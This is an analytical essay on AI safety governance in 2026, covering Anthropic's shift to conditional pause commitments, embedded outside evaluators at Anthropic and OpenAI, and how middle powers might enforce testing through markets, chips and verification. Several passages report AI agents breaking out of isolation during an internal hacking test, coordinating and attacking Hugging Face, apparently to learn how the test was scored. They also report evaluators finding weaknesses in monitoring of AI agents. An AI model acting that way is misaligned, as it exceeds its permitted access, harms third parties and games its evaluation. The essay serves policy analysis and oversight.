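In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic stop serving foreign customers the company wanted to keep. A developer can also choose to withdraw something others rely on, such as a safety promise. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it gave up a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In September it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Other organisations cannot replace a developer's restraint, but they can replace much of what else it contributes to a shared safety regime, often within months. To do so, they usually need the developer to give them access.

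### Who else could do it

A leading developer can hold back a dangerous model, publish evidence from tests, warn others about how criminals use its models, do safety research, and set an example that rivals feel they have to match. The times in the table are rough and come mostly from the cases below.

| Contribution | Who else could supply it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Nobody, unless a government compels the developer | No substitute |
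| Evidence from testing | Rivals, government institutes, non-profit evaluators | Weeks for a model on sale, one to two months to start work inside a willing company |
| Warnings about misuse | Victims, security firms, other developers | Days, but usually after an attack |
| Safety research | Rivals, universities, non-profits | At once for published methods, months or years for new ones |
| An example to rivals | Any developer that engineers and customers respect | Days for a promise, months to carry it out |

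In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned with people's intentions as its own. It saw worrying behaviour in two others, mainly around misuse. By the time the companies published their results, both had released newer models that the tests did not cover. A rival also has no way to examine models that a competitor is still training.

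Misuse is harder for outsiders to see. The developer can look for it in customers' requests, while other people generally learn of it from the damage. The victim may still be the first to report it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it.

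Safety research is easier to continue after a developer leaves, because anyone can keep using the developer's published methods. New work elsewhere is also attracting money. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But researchers need recent models to experiment on, because a method that works on an older model may fail on a more capable one.

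### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safety and security measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), and the commitment to pause did not depend on what other companies did. By February 2025, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had also published safety policies, according to METR's list. Anthropic's pledge was therefore part of an informal shared regime, although each company had written its own rules.

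The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It commits the company to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

In the first case, Anthropic is clearly ahead. It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

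In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make strong arguments that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

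A model counts as highly capable if it could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that matter for international security. For now, Anthropic asks whether a model could achieve two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

A single careless competitor can release Anthropic from both commitments. If that competitor is close behind, Anthropic has no significant lead and cannot say that all its competitors are careful. A careful competitor that keeps its precautions secret has the same effect, because Anthropic needs strong evidence. Delay also shrinks a lead, so if Anthropic were six months ahead of a rival that kept working, the first commitment would lapse before the six months were over. Anthropic can still choose to pause in any of these cases, but it has not promised to, and it judges for itself whether the conditions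 apply.

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

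This is a good argument about a pause that nobody copies, but a weaker one about the pledge, which could have influenced other companies before Anthropic ever had to pause. If a competitor adopted Anthropic's new rule word for word, each company would wait for strong evidence about the other's precautions, and they would satisfy the rule equally well if both were careful or if neither was. Conditional promises can hold a group together once its members are contributing, as with the three allies who each pay only if the others do, but one member has to contribute first.

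An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on LessWrong replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change, and that the old text had been clear about when Anthropic would pause. Both points are fair. People may still plan around a promise that its maker can revise, but they should have expected less of this one.

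In return, Anthropic promised more information, and it now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the precautions are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the decision. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

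Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked governments to impose restraint on all AI developers. In June he called for mandatory outside testing and an agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November he also proposed legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

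In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would also adopt the idea (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

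Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Detecting them also depends on the company's monitoring, which a test of the model alone cannot assess.

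Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR 33 days after Altman's pledge, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations 65 days after the pledge. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with the Apollo Research team at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
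| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records, according to the question |
| Control over publication | No veto over findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Evaluators' protection | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

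Anthropic gives METR company computers and office space, but METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. So even the evaluators with the deepest access at Anthropic could not take over its monitoring of customers for misuse. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

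Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also pays Accenture, a consulting company, to work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

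Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is examining what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

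Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued, apparently correctly, that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", whereas an employee could follow a problem into a neighbouring team. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of late September in which leading AI companies promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

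Six people are also a small team for a company of this size. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said they cannot audit a leading AI developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Small teams have still found problems. In March a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, reported similar results at OpenAI in October. Small teams can tell a company what to repair, but they cannot give the public much assurance about the parts they had no time to examine.

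### Outside testing and its limits

METR was reviewing companies' risks before Amodei made his offer. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages left out of the public version (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). The embedded teams extend this practice, which helps explain why they could begin so soon.

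The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best example of outsiders doing work that a company would normally do alone. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated with Redwood Research and reported on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

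This was fast, and it influenced a competitor, since Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. But investigators of such an attack need the agents' messages and reasoning, which the developer holds. Hugging Face could have shown them how the agents got in, but not what the agents had told one another. METR is now investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems, again with the company's agreement, but a developer that had left the shared regime could refuse such an investigation.

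Outside evaluators also bring a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to models that were already public and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that works inside several leading developers will be a more tempting target.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but they too need access to the models, and Britain's AISI reportedly did not get it for Mythos 5.1. The European Union's code of practice expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

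The United States and Britain set up the first AI safety institutes, and an international network soon had ten members, including Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an American agreement under which a developer could have a private company test its model once and then share the results with the network. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to concentrate on national security risks, assess foreign models and guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. The centre went on testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, but no longer primarily as a contribution to a common safety programme.

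The network carried on, and its members can still share methods and run them on any model they can obtain. Their first joint exercise, in November 2024, used an open-weight model from Meta. Keohane's argument that a regime can outlast its leader's commitment fits this fairly well, because the staff and procedures remained. But the other members cannot easily replace the American centre's connections with American developers, and Anthropic's June promise of more early access covered only the United States.

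### Why extra restraint cannot fill the gap

An example with invented numbers shows why restraint is different from testing. Three developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a serious accident if they follow a set of safety rules, and a 5% chance if they don't. If accidents at different developers are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are their individual risks.

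| Situation | Chance of an accident in one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three follow the rules | 2.97% | 26% |
| One leaves | 6.89% | 51% |
| One leaves and the others halve their own risk | 5.95% | 46% |
| One leaves and the others stop work entirely | 5% | 40% |
| All three leave | 14.26% | 79% |

When one of the three developers drops the commitment, the yearly risk of an accident more than doubles. Even if the other two shut down their laboratories, the risk will still be higher than when all three followed the rules. This is true whether or not accidents at different developers are independent, because the chance of an accident somewhere can never be lower than the chance of one at the developer that left.

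The three developers' risks roughly add up, so restraint is not quite a weakest-link good here. If leaving raised one developer's risk only to 2%, the other two could restore the old total by cutting theirs to about 0.5% each. Once the departing developer's risk alone exceeds 2.97%, the old total for the whole group, the other two can no longer restore it, because neither can cut its own risk below zero. Restraint then behaves like a weakest-link good, as with the sea wall that has one neglected stretch.

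This limit doesn't apply to replacing lost testing and research. A report of a dangerous flaw is equally useful whoever writes it, and two good evaluators can do the work of one that has stopped. Research can even lower the risk at the company that left. If universities and the other two developers found a method that cut every developer's risk by the same proportion, a cut of about 57% would bring the group's risk back to 2.97%.

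But the departing company has to use the method. If only the other two adopt it, the yearly risk is still 5.8%. A company that left because the rules slowed it down would probably accept a free technique that also makes its products more reliable, but refuse one that adds three months to training. Similarly, better testing could show that the company's risk is 5% rather than 1%, but that won't lower the risk until somebody acts on the finding.

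### Should the safer developers overtake?

The remaining developers might try to overtake the one that dropped the commitment. A safer company in the lead could take that developer's customers, hire its engineers and set the standard for the industry. Amodei calls his version of this strategy a "race to the top", and distinguishes it from merely trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

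Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he thinks one company's example spreads to others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible when engineers are scarce, though he is describing his own company's influence. This kind of pressure also works better for practices that require little sacrifice than for giving up months of progress.

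Altman's pledge is the most visible case of a rival following Anthropic's example. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise, and its evaluators began work two months later with narrower access. But OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face attack and had signed the White House Accord in the meantime, so nobody can tell how much of this was due to Anthropic.

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rejects the strategy partly because Anthropic's example leads others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices. He also thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. Both agree that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for overtaking anyone, though Amodei thinks the example has less force from there.

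Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the two remaining developers race to overtake the third, and their own risk rises from 1% to 2% each. If the third stays at 5%, the yearly total rises from 6.89% to 8.76%. The third company's risk would have to fall to about 3% just to bring the total back to 6.89%. Its rivals might achieve that by taking so many of its customers that it could no longer afford large models, or by shaming it into better precautions. But the race might also make the third company hurry, which would raise its risk too.

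Overtaking looks much better if only the most advanced developer can cause a serious accident. The yearly risk would then be 5% with the careless company in front and 2% with a safer one, even after the rush. But the events of 2026 suggest that a company can be dangerous without being in the lead. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, happened across the industry. If Anthropic was right that rivals would match its best hacking model within a year, a company that falls to second place would soon have the leader's present abilities, possibly without having improved its precautions.

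The plan also depends on everyone knowing which developers are safer. Anthropic concedes in its policy that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. If each company believes it is the responsible one, each has a reason to speed up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

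A safer developer that did get ahead would still have to decide whether to use its lead to slow down, as Anthropic's first commitment requires. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, cutting off the laggard's chip supply does not end that outcome, but it ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more.

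If the model is right, outside testing could do more to make up for lost restraint than the accident figures suggest. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack could not hold back any company's models, but the attack helped convince Amodei that his company should slow down. Amodei already took such risks seriously, though. A developer that dropped the rules because it thought the danger was exaggerated would be harder to convince, and might not let evaluators in to collect evidence.

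## Whether a coalition of middle powers could uphold AI safety rules

A developer that has dropped its safety rules can refuse outside evaluators unless a government compels it to admit them. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so other governments have to press them from outside, through access to things the companies need, such as customers, chips and chipmaking machines. In September 2026 twenty middle powers called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, and the EU already had legal powers to examine them. These states could probably keep testing and incident reporting going without American help. They are unlikely to make an unwilling United States or China hold back a dangerous model, but they could help verify an agreement if the two governments made one.

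### Two declarations

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. Eight of the countries were EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others included Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

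The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories did not directly ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out.

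Neither the United States nor China signed, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also lists Britain, France, Japan and India as missing. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent", especially as its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had committed Britain in his own United Nations speech to leading on a global AI agreement. The government may have been cautious because AISI, the British testing institute, depends on American developers for early access to their models, but this is a guess.

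Britain, France and Japan did sign a second text seven weeks later. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Five of the states had also signed the September call. Governments and companies promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to keep the means to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. That promise could matter a great deal, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test at the company.

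The Paris text was easier for companies to accept. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could sign without giving new evaluators access. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar in Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he did not object to its contents but that voluntary standards had not worked before. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

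### What the EU has enforced

The EU does not depend on such promises. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

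The office can first ask a company for documents and explanations. If these are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, then demand changes. In an extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, a Commission spokesman said in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The fixed sum is higher only for companies with turnover below €500 million, so the limit for the leading developers is 3%.

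In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

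A group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament then urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They pointed out in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, also favours enforcement over diplomacy. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the threat of prison or fines in the billions would quickly change how executives behave.

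### Making market access conditional

In an October article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could make AI developers' access to their combined markets depend on testing models before release and on independent audits. Together these countries produce roughly 29% of world GDP, compared with about 26% for the United States.

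The members would first have to agree on the tests and recognise one another's auditors. A developer would submit its model, auditors would examine the model and the company's precautions, and a regulator would decide whether to allow the model on the market. If the regulator refused, cloud companies, app stores and business customers in every member country would have to stop offering or using the model. The EU could start soon because it has the law and the staff. Most of the others would have to pass new laws, and the EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act to enforcement. Open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

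An example with invented numbers shows why a larger market gives a coalition more leverage. Suppose three months of extra testing would cost a developer 5% of its annual profit if it delayed a model everywhere. The developer sees a 25% chance that refusing would shut it out of the market for a year. If the EU acts alone and supplies 15% of the developer's profit, refusing has an expected cost of 3.75% of annual profit, so the developer refuses. If a coalition supplies 30%, the expected cost rises to 7.5%, and the developer would rather accept the delay.

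But the developer can lose less by releasing the model at once in the rest of the world and delaying it only in the coalition, which costs 30% of 5%, or 1.5%. The coalition's citizens then get a tested model three months late, while criminals elsewhere can use the untested one against them immediately. A market rule therefore has more effect on things a company can't do separately for each country, such as how it trains a model, protects it from theft and monitors it internally. Leicht accepts this logic in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, writing that rules on market entry become rules on development because developers can't feasibly build a wholly separate product for each market.

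He doubts that the EU will enforce such rules once they become a burden, because developers can ask the American government to intervene. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* says the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. But American pressure does not always work, since the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different digital law. Answering requests for information costs the companies little, and the EU has yet to order a leading developer to do something expensive.

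A ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it. European organisations lost access to two of Anthropic's models for weeks in June, and under a ban the Commission itself would cut them off from such tools. Developers know this, which makes a complete ban a less credible threat than a fine.

### Pooling the testers

The European Commission can legally require access to a model sold in Europe, but its testing facilities are new. Britain's AISI has years of experience but relies on developers' consent. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models for it. It could in principle appoint British experts if the EU and Britain agreed on how to protect the company's secrets.

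Governments have begun to pool some of this work. In October Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information on new capabilities and evaluation methods, and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in November and covers AI security and international governance. Such arrangements cost little and need few members. They also avoid duplication, since one institute can test whether a model can hack while another tests whether it can help with biological weapons, and both can use the results.

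Countries cannot gain access by pooling their powers if none of them has it already. The European Commission has much weaker powers over models that a company keeps for its own use and never sells in Europe, and those are the models that embedded evaluators were meant to examine.

### Restricting chips

Leading models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and middle powers control several stages of their production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it gets the mirrors for them from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory used with these chips, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits.

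The Netherlands already requires export licences for ASML's most advanced machines and has not allowed any exports of its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. To put pressure on American developers, it would have to refuse licences for machines going to factories in the United States and in Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made, so TSMC would be the first company to suffer.

A ban on new chipmaking machines would work slowly, because existing factories would keep running and the shortage would appear only when they could not expand, perhaps a year or more later. Refusing spare parts and repairs would reduce output within months. If Taiwan stopped shipping finished chips, new supplies would dry up within weeks. But no restriction would affect data centres that already have their chips. If American computing capacity would otherwise double in a year, a complete embargo would leave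 developers with their current capacity, half of what they had planned for. This could delay the next generation of models, but developers could keep running the current one.

Retaliation could come faster. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, and chip designers everywhere depend on American software. Washington could also cut off access to models again. A Dutch dispute with China in 2025 shows how exposed a middle power can be. At the end of September, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of simple chips within weeks, and the Dutch suspended the order after seven weeks.

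The states that hold these chokepoints also depend heavily on American protection. Japan and South Korea rely on the American nuclear umbrella, Taiwan on American arms, and the Netherlands on NATO. Since 2023, EU law has allowed member states to respond together to economic coercion. A coalition could also compensate the Dutch for lost trade, but it could not replace South Korea's American nuclear guarantee.

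Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal". Elsewhere he has argued that middle powers building their own model should threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if the United States tries to stop them. The two positions are compatible, because a threat can discourage an attack even if carrying it out would be ruinous, as with nuclear weapons. Such a threat works better for defending something the coalition already has than for forcing the United States to give something up.

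A deal in which the allies supplied chips in return for continued access to the best models would be less dangerous, but they might fear that the United States would abandon it once it no longer needed them. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that the allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. An American president seems very unlikely to accept this, and using a kill switch could start a war.

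### Checking an agreement between the great powers

Middle powers could uphold AI safety rules more easily if Washington and Beijing wanted an agreement but did not trust each other to keep it. Neither would readily let the other's inspectors into data centres holding commercial and military secrets, but both might accept inspectors from countries that have no leading AI developer.

Each government would first declare its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would compare the declarations with production and sales records, many of which are in Taiwan and South Korea, to look for missing chips. They would then visit the data centres and monitor power use and network traffic. To find out whether a company was training a forbidden model, they might repeat a sample of its recorded calculations on equipment that both sides trusted. This step is the least developed, because inspectors would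 have to check what a chip had computed without learning the secrets in the computation.

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that relies on this kind of monitoring, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.) The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power used to train models, tracked chips and banned research leading towards superintelligence. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. Having the two great powers lead makes sense, because three careful developers cannot make up for a fourth that races ahead.

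Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) similarly concludes that Britain can use its G20 presidency in 2027 to lead on rules against losing control of AI, but that it needs American and Chinese support. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, which is at least a starting point.

Smaller states have done the technical work for such an agreement before. In 1976 Sweden persuaded governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva to set up a group of seismologists, who worked out how to detect secret nuclear tests by sharing earthquake data. When governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban twenty years later, its monitoring network drew on the group's work. This made the ban easier to verify, but the treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China never ratified it. The network operates anyway and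 has detected North Korea's tests.

Neutral inspectors also depend on their hosts' cooperation. After the Korean War, officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia checked whether either side was bringing in new weapons. The American-led command in the South ended inspections there in 1956, complaining that the North was evading them. Most signatories of the Paris Declaration are American allies, so China might object to them as inspectors. The September call has a more varied list of signatories, including Singapore, Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa, which would make it a better source of inspectors.

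### Who would have to join

The minimum viable group, the smallest one that gains by acting without the rest, differs a great deal between these instruments.

| Instrument | Smallest group that could make it work | Who gains by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | The EU for modest demands, with several other large markets for costly ones | Countries that get new models sooner and avoid a quarrel with Washington |
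| Pooled testing | One experienced institute and one government that can compel access | Hardly anyone, since members would publish many results |
| Chip restrictions | The Netherlands for the machines, Taiwan for most finished chips | Rival suppliers, and states that Washington rewards for loyalty |
| Verification | The United States, China and inspectors both accept | Any country where a developer could carry on unobserved |

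The EU resembles the largest ally in the theory, which pays for protection alone while smaller allies rely on it. If the EU's rules made a company train models more carefully, users in Britain and Brazil would benefit even if their governments passed no law and risked no tariff. That may be one reason the EU has gone further than the others. A wider coalition should start with the countries that are ready, as the trade arbitration scheme did. If it required a minimum level of participation before taking effect, as the Kyoto Protocol did, India or Japan could demand concessions in return for joining.

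The Dutch government might be able to restrict the chip supply on its own, but it would then be the obvious target for retaliation. It would want firm promises of help before acting. Its partners would have good reason to make those promises, but some would have an incentive to back out once the United States imposed its first tariff.

### The two blocs

The great powers are also organising the middle powers into partnerships of their own. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. Members hope for investment and a secure place in the American supply chain. They could still test American models for danger, but if South Korea threatened to withhold memory chips, it would undermine the supply chain it joined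 Pax Silica to protect.

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai and presented it as a way for developing countries to share in the technology. This should appeal to countries that cannot build models or afford the best American ones. Chinese developers already give many models away, while under the September call Kenya would get a share in an institution that does not exist yet.

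Bremmer (2026), a political scientist and founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, fears the two powers will lock countries into bilateral deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security that are hard to undo. This could weaken safety rules, because a government asked to refuse an unsafe model might find that its hospitals and tax office already run on it. Brookings, an American think tank, recommends a modest collective effort that preserves enough capacity and choice for countries to keep their bargaining power without confronting either side.

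### Should they try to restrain the great powers?

In 2025, two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, made the much bolder argument that a coalition of middle powers could deter anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. Leicht says the plan relies on a threat to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He calls it "admirably honest" because he agrees that nothing milder would be enough. But he thinks it is politically impossible, because the members would risk everything on one threat, with no way to back down, and any of them could gain a great deal by defecting.

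The case for the plan is that ordinary economic costs matter little if superintelligence could destroy the countries concerned. A government that believed this might accept severe retaliation. But the threat deters only if Washington believes that Canada or Japan would attack US digital systems, despite relying on US protection, over a danger that many of their own voters doubt. There is little reason to believe the threat until one of these governments has accepted a much smaller loss for AI safety.

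Leicht argues more broadly that safety advocates should stop trying to control American AI development from abroad. He thinks the attempt lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as European imports and makes advocates look indifferent to their own countries' interests. He wants them to help middle powers defend against criminals who misuse AI, avoid economic decline and stay out of wars. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argue that these countries can compete best at putting AI to use.

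This is good advice about crime, because a hospital with well-defended computers is safer whoever built the attacker's model. It is less convincing about loss of control, which also worried the September signatories, because nobody knows how to make a country resilient to an AI system much more capable than its defenders. Middle powers can also do both. Testing institutes help them find out what they must defend against, and an EU request for incident reports takes nothing from a hospital's security budget. The conflict Leicht describes arises mainly with measures that would require a government to use its limited influence in Washington.

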